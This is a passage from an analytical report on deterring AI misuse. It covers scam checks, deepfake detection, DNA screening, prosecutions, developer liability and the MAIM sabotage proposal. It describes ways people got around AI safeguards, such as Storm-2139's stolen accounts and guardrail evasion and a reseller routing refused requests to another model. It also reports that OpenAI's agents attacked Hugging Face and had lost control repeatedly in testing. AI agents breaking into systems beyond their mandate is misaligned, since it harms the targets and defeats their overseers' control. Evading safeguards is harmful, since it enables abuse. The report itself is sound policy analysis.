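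Companies can protect themselves with call-back checks, in which an employee who receives a payment request calls the supposed sender on a number from the company's own records, not one from the message. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of senior colleagues. A call to the real finance chief would probably have exposed the fraud, however realistic the video was. The check works best when it applies to every large payment, because fraudsters often claim that a request is too urgent or secret to confirm. It doesn't help victims of romance scams, because the person they would need to call doesn't exist.

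Phone companies can make it harder to fake a caller's number. In the American system, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs the call to vouch for the number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. This can expose someone imitating a bank's number, but not a fraudster calling from their own number. Both scams OpenAI reported moved victims to messaging apps, where phone companies could not monitor the conversation.

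### What deepfake detectors can miss

Detection software looks for traces of AI generation, such as lip movements that don't match the speech or statistical patterns in the sound. It learns these traces from known fakes, so it may miss fakes made by a newer generator.

Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set released in 2025, contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had encountered online in 2024. The researchers scored detectors on how well they ranked fakes above genuine material. Compared with their results on older test sets, leading open-source detectors scored about 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic experts. Generators and detectors have both changed since, so these figures are stronger evidence of the danger of relying on old test sets than of how detectors perform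 today.

Scammers can also use real people. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that had built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on these apps talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid real people to make live video calls and follow users on social media. A deepfake detector would have correctly classified those calls as genuine, which might have made users trust the apps more.

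App stores were better placed to intervene, but the studio designed its software to evade detection. One part activated only while a store was reviewing the app, and the studio varied its code to hide the links between apps. Anthropic shared these details with Apple and Google.

### How platforms find coordinated accounts

Social media companies can ban accounts for pretending to be independent of one another, without deciding whether their posts are true. They can compare login addresses, devices and phone numbers, which outsiders cannot see. Other clues are public. One operation in OpenAI's report used Facebook pages posing as Argentine news outlets to defend an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The operators had registered all the pages within two days, and Facebook listed managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

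A genuine news outlet might have staff abroad, so that alone proves little. But several unrelated outlets would be unlikely to open in the same two days, have managers in the same distant countries and publish comments from the same source.

The campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, shows why this later check matters, because it apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. The operator, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, claimed that teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

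The platforms did more to hinder the campaign. The operator said they removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI found few surviving posts, and hardly anyone had seen them. The most-viewed video had four views. Posts that the platforms had deleted may have reached more people.

The same operator also described using platforms' rules against critics of the Chinese government. The operator claimed that colleagues had provoked one dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that imitated his. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, but by late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account, and impostor accounts appeared in searches for his name. A platform that acts automatically on the number of complaints can silence the victim, so it also needs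 to check whether the complaints are coordinated.

### What labels and provenance records can prove

A provenance record describes where a file came from and how someone edited it. Under C2PA, the main technical standard, a camera or editing program attaches the record and signs it together with a hash of the file. A valid signature shows which key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It cannot show that the scene was real, because someone could use a trustworthy camera to photograph a fake image on a screen. A missing record proves very little, since most genuine files have never had one and a screenshot of a file does not include its record.

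Some AI companies also watermark the images their models generate with a pattern that software can detect but people cannot see. The watermark can survive some editing and shows that a particular generator probably made the image. People running their own open-weight generator can leave it out.

Text is easier to disguise. Several propagandists in OpenAI's report removed long dashes from ChatGPT's writing because readers associate them with AI. Removing them garbled a sentence in an article on a Ghanaian website.

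Even an accurate label may leave out the most important fact. One account in the campaign against Takaichi posted five cartoons on the art site Pixiv, four of them labelled as AI-generated, but viewers could not tell from the labels that the cartoons were part of a covert Chinese operation.

### Measuring reach

AI makes posts easy to produce, but it does not provide an audience. The Chinese operator reported that one unit had published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments.

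A Russia-linked operator generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, posted by different accounts. The tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. Six tweets are a small sample, but they suggest that an existing audience matters much more for reach than the use of AI. Platforms may therefore achieve more by acting against a few large accounts than by deleting thousands of small ones.

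Investigators often rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far content spreads beyond its first audience. OpenAI rated three of its cases as follows.

| Operation | Reach that OpenAI found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the alleged cult leader in Argentina | Pages with a few hundred followers; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | One page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news websites | Low 4 |
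| Posts for the Russian network Rybar and related accounts | Accounts with tens of thousands of followers or more; no mainstream coverage | High 3 |

Rybar's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, so its posts may well have had the most readers, yet it has the lowest rating of the three. The other two rank higher because their articles reached established news outlets. The scale does not measure readership or whether anyone changed their mind.

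News editors can also stop propaganda. Many of the African articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research database and found no trace of him. An editor could have run the same searches before publishing.

### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Biology laboratories often order synthetic DNA online. A supplier can check both the order and the customer, whichever AI model the customer used.

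Screening software compares an order with known "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under an earlier American framework, suppliers were expected to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the code), including overlapping stretches, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Checking shorter stretches can reveal smaller dangerous fragments but also tends to produce more false matches, because harmless organisms share some genes with dangerous ones.

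When the software finds a match, the supplier needs to know who the customer is and whether they have a good reason for the order, because a vaccine laboratory may need the same sequence as an attacker. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness office, also recommends verifying each recipient and recording each transfer when customers pass the material on.

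Tests have found serious gaps. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered fragments of a historical pandemic virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and the test predated the current American rules.

AI creates another gap because it can design proteins that may work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening tools had missed many such designs. After an update, the tools caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team never made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic.

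Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, a watermark for AI-designed proteins, to help suppliers assess such orders. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept that does not impair the protein's function. Like image watermarks, it would not help identify designs from tools that don't apply it.

### Why it helps to keep offenders guessing

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also proposes making it hard for offenders to find out which suppliers might let an order through.

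Offenders are easier to catch when they don't know which suppliers screen orders. Suppose, as a simplified version of these goals, that 80% of suppliers screen and each of those catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. An offender who chooses a supplier at random has a 72% chance of getting caught, while one who knows which suppliers don't screen can use them and have no chance of getting caught this way. Honest researchers who must use approved suppliers need to know which ones qualify, but a list that tells them also helps an offender identify the rest.

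### Who has to screen

Screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the White House science office (OSTP) set out a plan to make federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening.

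On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 DNA screening framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides with approved software, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the software and the suppliers, who previously vouched for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

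The policy also covers new benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory. They must normally block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.

The requirement is tied to federal funding, so companies and individuals without that funding can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the market, but neither had become law when NTI published its analysis on 12 November. A future administration could also revise the policy without Congress. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) points to screening efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers.

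*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on an article in *Science*, reports that experts generally welcomed the November policy but doubted that it goes far enough. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that it exempts the shortest sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to carry it out.

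### The biological work Anthropic disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Some involved making viruses more dangerous or studying how they evade the immune system, and others involved toxins. The scientists worked in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and reached it by disguising their location or going through resellers. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Much the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines.

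Anthropic's filters on biology requests confined one researcher to older, weaker models, which Anthropic believes gave mostly clerical help. But the filters let most of the toxin work through, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. One reseller built a system to send a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, its operator was back within days.

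These cases do not show how common weapons work is. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

DNA screening would probably have done little to stop the researchers in the five cases. A scientist at a recognised laboratory can pass a customer check, and one of the groups probably already had virus samples. Screening is more useful against a skilled person acting alone, the kind of offender Esvelt hopes it will obstruct. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, because these would reduce the harm from any outbreak, natural or deliberate.

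## Are offenders punished, and does the threat of punishment deter them?

Police have arrested some people suspected of using AI to commit crimes, and courts have convicted a few. Most known cases involve people who lived where the investigating police could arrest them. The threat of punishment is much weaker for a criminal whose country won't extradite them, and weaker still for an intelligence officer following orders.

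### Laws against what offenders do

Most malicious use of AI breaks laws that are older than the technology. Breaking into a computer is illegal whether a person or an AI agent types the commands, and deceiving people for money is fraud even if an AI wrote the messages. The same laws protect AI users. An American hacker agreed to plead guilty to two felonies after breaking into Disney through a tampered AI art tool, according to 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty*.

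The US government has relied on these existing offences. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the federal laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and any other criminal law that applies. It creates no new offence and raises no penalty.

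The priority in section 4 covers people who use AI to enter or damage a computer illegally, or who use it during such an intrusion to commit another crime. The Cambodian romance scammers described earlier persuaded their victims to send money and did not need to break into a computer. Wire fraud law could cover their scams, but section 4 does not make such scams a priority. The section also provides no money for more investigators.

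Some members of Congress want laws aimed specifically at AI. In November 2025, two representatives proposed the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would increase penalties for fraud committed with AI's help (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials*, 2025). Another bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, targets digital impersonation of real or imaginary people (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026).

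### Laws against making or supplying a tool

If the tool itself is illegal, police can act before anyone uses it. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 outlaws AI models that offenders have adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, only the images were illegal before, and offenders were selling the models for significant profits.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating these images. The maximum sentence is five years. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers a downloadable model and a website that runs one for customers. It applies to British citizens and companies even when they act abroad, and company directors who knowingly allow the offence are guilty too. Someone accused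 of possessing or supplying a model has a defence if they prove they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was.

Section 72 did not take effect when the act became law in the spring of 2026. The official text, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, still marked it "prospective" in late August, so courts could not yet convict anyone under it. The same act bans "nudification" apps, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

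If a law bans only abuse images, prosecutors have to find the images. The Justice Department's *Charlotte Man Sentenced To 6 ½ Years* reports that a federal judge in North Carolina sentenced a man to 78 months for possessing abuse images, some of them AI-generated. A law against the AI tools themselves could also cover someone who sells a model but keeps no images.

This approach works best for tools that have almost no legitimate use. Hacking tools such as Artex, which attackers have used, are harder to ban because security testers need similar software to check networks with the owners' permission. Lawmakers could ban possession only for people who intend to commit a crime, but prosecutors would then have to prove that intent.

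### Who has been caught

In October 2024 a Tokyo court convicted 25-year-old Ryuki Hayashi of creating a computer virus with generative AI, Japan's first conviction for a crime involving the technology. He received a three-year sentence, suspended for four years (Dissent, 2024, *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*), so he would normally avoid prison if he committed no further crimes in that time. Hayashi said he wrote the program in less than six hours (Protos, *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*). Police arrested him in May 2024, about 14 months after he wrote it (iHLS, *Hacker Sentenced for Using AI to Develop Ransomware*), and he was sentenced five months later.

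Other Japanese suspects are younger. In December 2025 Tokyo police served an arrest warrant on a 17-year-old over the theft of about 7.25 million customer records from an internet café chain. He allegedly used a program he created with ChatGPT, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). He had announced the attack in advance and reported its success live on social media. Jiji Press also reports that police came across him while investigating another group of minors and served the warrant about nine months after the company disclosed the possible theft. Separately, police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 who allegedly used ChatGPT to help create fraudulent mobile phone contracts (The Jordan Times' *Japanese teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts*).

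South Korean police announced a larger case on 26 October 2026. Seven suspects allegedly stole 8.2 million personal records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals and private academies. They demanded a total of 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 of the organisations, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026).

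The alleged ringleader began using an AI coding agent and Artex at the end of August. Police say that he broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days (何, 2026, *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*). That is about one every 18 hours, compared with one every 12 days for the roughly 30 earlier victims, who were spread over about a year. By 23 October, ten days after the end of the 44-day period, police had detained him and referred him to prosecutors. That is a quick arrest for computer crime, but he had already used AI to reach most of his alleged victims.

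These cases are weak evidence of an average offender's chance of getting caught. Someone who boasts about an attack on social media is easier to find than someone who keeps quiet, and a list like this leaves out thieves who are never identified. In some cases police may also never learn that AI was involved.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A company can sue offenders without waiting for a prosecutor. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It was pursuing a group it calls Storm-2139, which sold access to abused AI accounts.

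Microsoft alleges that members of the group collected customers' login details exposed online, used them to enter AI accounts and got past the safeguards. It says they then sold the access with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent (Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025)). Information Security Buzz describes three tiers: creators developed the tools, providers distributed them and users made the images.

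About two months after filing suit, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) lists the company's aims as stopping the defendants' conduct, continuing to dismantle the operation and deterring others. The company had also identified two members of the operation in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. All this comes from Microsoft's own statements and its *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*, whose allegations a court has yet to test.

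Suing has some advantages over prosecution. The standard of proof is lower, and a judge can order internet companies to hand over records or domain names even when the defendants are abroad. Naming hackers publicly also takes away their anonymity. But a civil court cannot send the defendants to prison, and an American judgment is hard to enforce in Iran.

Companies can sue offenders and win, as Google did against the operators of a Russian botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2022 the court entered a default judgment for Google and ordered the defendants to pay its legal costs. It also found that Google had reason to believe they had offered to hand over the botnet's cryptocurrency keys for $2 million, according to King & Spalding's *Southern District of New York Issues Terminating Sanctions*. If they did make that offer, they were probably not very afraid of the court.

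### Why the chance of being caught matters more than the sentence

In the deterrence condition given at the start, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught, but real offenders do not seem to treat the two alike. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of decades of research by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found that the evidence of deterrence is much more consistent for the certainty of punishment than for its severity. The evidence on certainty is mostly about the chance of arrest, and mostly concerns ordinary crime, not hacking.

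One likely reason is that people care less about the distant future. If someone counts each year in prison as *d* times as bad as the year before, a sentence of *n* years weighs as much as

(1 − *dⁿ*) / (1 − *d*)

first years. With an invented *d* of 0.7, a three-year sentence counts as 2.19 and a six-year sentence as 2.94. Doubling the sentence therefore adds only 34% to its weight, while doubling the chance of being caught doubles the expected penalty. Slow justice weakens the threat for the same reason.

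The chance of being caught for computer crime appears low. The US Justice Department says its computer crime and intellectual property section has secured more than 180 convictions since 2020, or roughly 30 a year. Americans reported over $20 billion in cybercrime losses in a single year, 26% more than the year before. These figures overstate how rarely offenders are caught, because other federal and state prosecutors also bring cases and one offender can have thousands of victims. Even so, longer sentences for AI-assisted fraud would probably deter few people unless police also caught more offenders.

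Punishment may also fail to stop the person punished. In September 2026 a court sentenced Cameron Wagenius, an American soldier, to 70 months for hacking telecommunications companies and trying to extort money from them. *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (Krebs, 2026) reports that prosecutors say Wagenius had help from a man who pleaded guilty in 2019 to running a botnet. *Convicted Hacker Umbreon Arrested on Suspicion of Aiding ShinyHunters* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old in their investigation of ShinyHunters. Unnamed sources identified the suspect as a convicted hacker. The reoffending is only alleged in both cases, and two cases can't show how common it is.

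### What takedowns achieve

The best evidence on police action against cybercrime comes from studies of "booters", websites that charge a small fee to knock a chosen target offline by flooding it with traffic. Researchers can count these attacks, so they can check whether the number falls after an arrest or a takedown.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of law enforcement action on booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. It used five years of attack records and compared the number of attacks after each action with the number a statistical model predicted without it. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. A larger FBI operation in December 2018, which combined takedowns with arrests, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

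They also studied a British campaign that involved no arrests. The National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The advertisements may have worked because many customers were young people who hadn't thought of themselves as criminals. But the advertisements weren't assigned at random, so some other difference between the two countries could explain the result.

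A later wave of takedowns began in December 2022. Vu, Collier and colleagues found in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) that over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but under new addresses that attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks fell by 20 to 40% for at most about six weeks. A second wave the following year had little effect on the number of attacks.

Groups that resell stolen AI access, such as Storm-2139, resemble booters in that a few sellers serve many casual customers, who may give up if the service disappears. Takedowns could therefore help, but police would have to repeat them. Takedowns would do less against the misuse of open-weight models, because a customer who has already downloaded one no longer needs the seller.

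### Offenders abroad

A country can charge people who attack its computers from abroad, but it normally needs another government's help to arrest them. The cases in the table were not reported to involve AI, but they show how American prosecutors have reached foreign hackers, often after an arrest in a third country. *Syrian Hacker Gets Prison Time in US After Over a Decade* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the dates of the Syrian case, and The Washington Times (2026) gives the Russian's sentence.

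| Offender | How long it took | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian who sold access to company networks | Police in Rome made the arrest; sentence in March 2026 | 81 months in prison | Justice Department, The Washington Times |
| Member of a ransomware conspiracy | Arrest in Spain in June 2024; extradition the following April | Guilty plea; alleged partner still wanted | Justice Department |
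| Ransomware group's negotiator | Arrest abroad in December 2023; transfer after 8 months; guilty plea 11 months after that | Prison sentence | Justice Department |
| Syrian who hijacked a news agency's Twitter account | Attack in 2013; sentence in October 2026 | 42 months in prison | Kovacs |

A hacker who never leaves a country that protects them can avoid arrest indefinitely. The United States is offering up to $11 million for information about the alleged partner in the second case. A charge still limits where a suspect can travel, and a large reward gives associates a reason to inform on them.

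Prosecutors can also charge people at home who help offenders abroad. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that in October 2026 US authorities charged 14 people and raided dozens of "laptop farms" in Texas, which house company laptops that someone abroad operates remotely. The scheme used stolen identities to get North Korean operatives remote jobs and took $3 million from 70 American employers. The same approach could work against people who resell AI access to banned users, if the resellers live where police can reach them.

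State-sponsored groups are much harder to punish. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized domains used by QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group that has attacked American targets since at least 2018. Seizing domains disrupts a group without punishing anyone, and the group can register new ones. The department's announcement named the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among the victims. Two days later the department corrected this to "among the targets", because its court filing claimed fewer successful break-ins (Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*). Such mistakes make it easier for the accused government to dismiss the evidence.

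Governments sometimes use financial sanctions when they can't make arrests. On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it accused of spreading AI-generated disinformation about the American election for Russian military intelligence. Sanctions freeze the target's American assets and bar Americans from doing business with it. They can hurt a company that needs foreign banks and suppliers, but they probably matter less to this organisation, which according to the Treasury ran its AI tools on its own server with support from Russian military intelligence.

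### Whether developers should pay for misuse

AI developers have money and known addresses, unlike many of the people who misuse their models. A fraud victim may have no realistic chance of compensation unless they can sue the developer. Supporters of liability also argue that developers choose the safeguards, so they should bear some of the cost when those safeguards are too weak. Otherwise a developer can undercut its competitors by spending less on safety while other people suffer the damage.

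The main argument against holding developers liable is that the offender decided to commit the crime. People don't usually hold a phone company responsible for a fraudulent call. Developers who feared lawsuits might also refuse harmless requests more often, which would hurt security testers and biologists most. And the developer of an open-weight model could face claims over copies it can't monitor or withdraw.

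Liability for negligence tries to balance these concerns by asking whether the developer took reasonable care. American courts sometimes express this as a comparison. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the reduction in the chance of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that better monitoring would cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $50 million theft from 10% to 4% (all invented figures). It would prevent an expected loss of $3 million, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. If the monitoring also cost innocent customers $1.5 million in blocked work, the total cost would be $3.5 million and skipping it would be reasonable. Much of the dispute is about how to count those customers' losses.

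Victims would also have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the damage. For example, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen Claude key for about three weeks. A company attacked during that time might argue that Anthropic should have noticed sooner. Anthropic could reply that its customer had lost the key and that the attacker would have switched to another model.

Criminal charges against a developer would be harder still. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the computer crime law named in section 4, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) discusses the law in relation to a different problem, AI agents that broke into other organisations without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.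 Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring charges over such hacks under current law. The attorney Elimu Kajunju disagrees and argues that after several incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do.

Public debate has focused on these incidents, as PBS News' *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) describes. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). A ruling against OpenAI would not settle who pays for misuse, because no criminal customer was involved in the attack. Kajunju's argument also applies only partly to misuse, because every large developer knows that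 some of its users are criminals without necessarily knowing that a particular user is one.

A law could make developers liable only once they have that knowledge. Britain's offence on child abuse image generators treats internet hosts this way. A host that unknowingly stores such a model commits no offence if it promptly removes the model or blocks access after finding out. The British government also says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models other people misuse. Such a rule protects companies from liability for crimes they could not have known about. However, it could discourage them from looking for misuse, so lawmakers would have to combine it with a duty to monitor.

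## Can states deter one another from dangerous AI development?

Courts and AI companies have little power over a government that builds its own AI, but a rival government could threaten to wreck the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

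### The case for mutual sabotage

Superintelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one country had it, that country might quickly develop weapons its rivals could not resist, perhaps even a way to disable their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they believe its builders mean well, and they may not believe it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

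They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Each generation of AI would design a better one, so a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

Rivals would respond in steps. They would begin by spying on the project to learn what it was doing and where it was vulnerable. Next, they would sabotage it covertly, for example by having an insider tamper with training so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then attack the building itself, though Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the government behind the project a chance to back down before the next.

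Most of this is deterrence by denial, since the threat is that the project will fail. Attacks on other targets would add punishment.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage arises naturally but has to be maintained. They want governments to discuss what would provoke them and let rivals verify what they are doing. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

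### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM refers to Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which each side keeps enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither can gain by striking first. Under MAIM, states do strike first, because they have to disable a project before it succeeds. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic that kept the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war.

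In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective. For example, a missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see where it came from and be confident of hitting back. They find that AI development meets none of the seven as clearly.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these conditions do not matter, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. The risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China both have them. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a system that is easier to verify, which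 is a more modest aim than permanent peace.

### Whether rivals would notice in time

A government can only sabotage a project it knows about. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how intelligence agencies could misjudge a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence, which could start a needless conflict. They might also miss a new model design that let China move ahead without many more chips, which could leave no time to act.

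Chips and data centres are relatively easy to track, but AI also improves through better algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by how much the company had achieved with limited infrastructure. Arnold adds that both governments would have reason to spread false information to make their projects look less advanced. A spy who gets close enough to judge a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival may not tolerate spying for the sake of stability.

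Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They also argue that the largest projects are hard to hide, because their data centres are huge and give off too much heat to be built underground easily. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but the threat of sabotage won't deter a government that expects to keep its project secret.

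Deterrence also depends on how quickly AI advances. Arnold cites a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, which would leave no time for a cautious response. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections suggest that an intelligence recursion would take months to years. Because this has never happened, a government would have to plan without knowing which timescale is right.

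### Whether states could agree on a line

Deterrence works best when both sides know what would provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest example of such a provocation is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI with full autonomy. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that treating this as the red line would be too late and too hard to monitor. AI systems take over research gradually, so a government could advance in small steps without ever clearly crossing the line. A company might also move quickly from permitted uses, such as automated programming, to forbidden ones.

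Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no country has taken down the American power grid to test that threshold. The example is less helpful than it seems, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas two governments could look at the same AI laboratory and honestly disagree about whether humans were still directing its research.

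They also suggest that inspections could later allow more precise lines. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help states demand those inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government would need inspections to know when a rival had crossed the line, but could obtain them only by threatening to respond if the rival crossed it.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to observe than what researchers do with the chips. An earlier line would also block many harmless and useful projects, which MIRI accepts. It has less reason than most to object to an overly broad rule, because it favours halting progress towards superintelligence altogether.

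### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could already sabotage frontier AI projects. Many companies have weak security, their data centres are large targets, and rivals could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MIRI doubts that cyberattacks would do more than slow a project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice tampering and return to an earlier copy. If they save a copy every day and discover the tampering within a week, they lose about a week's work. Malicious software can also destroy equipment, but Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Mazarr considers physical attacks impractical because he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without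 using nuclear weapons.

MIRI also cites tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis between governments. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, but both kept developing AI, though more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited, and participants' choices in a game are weak evidence of what real sabotage could achieve.

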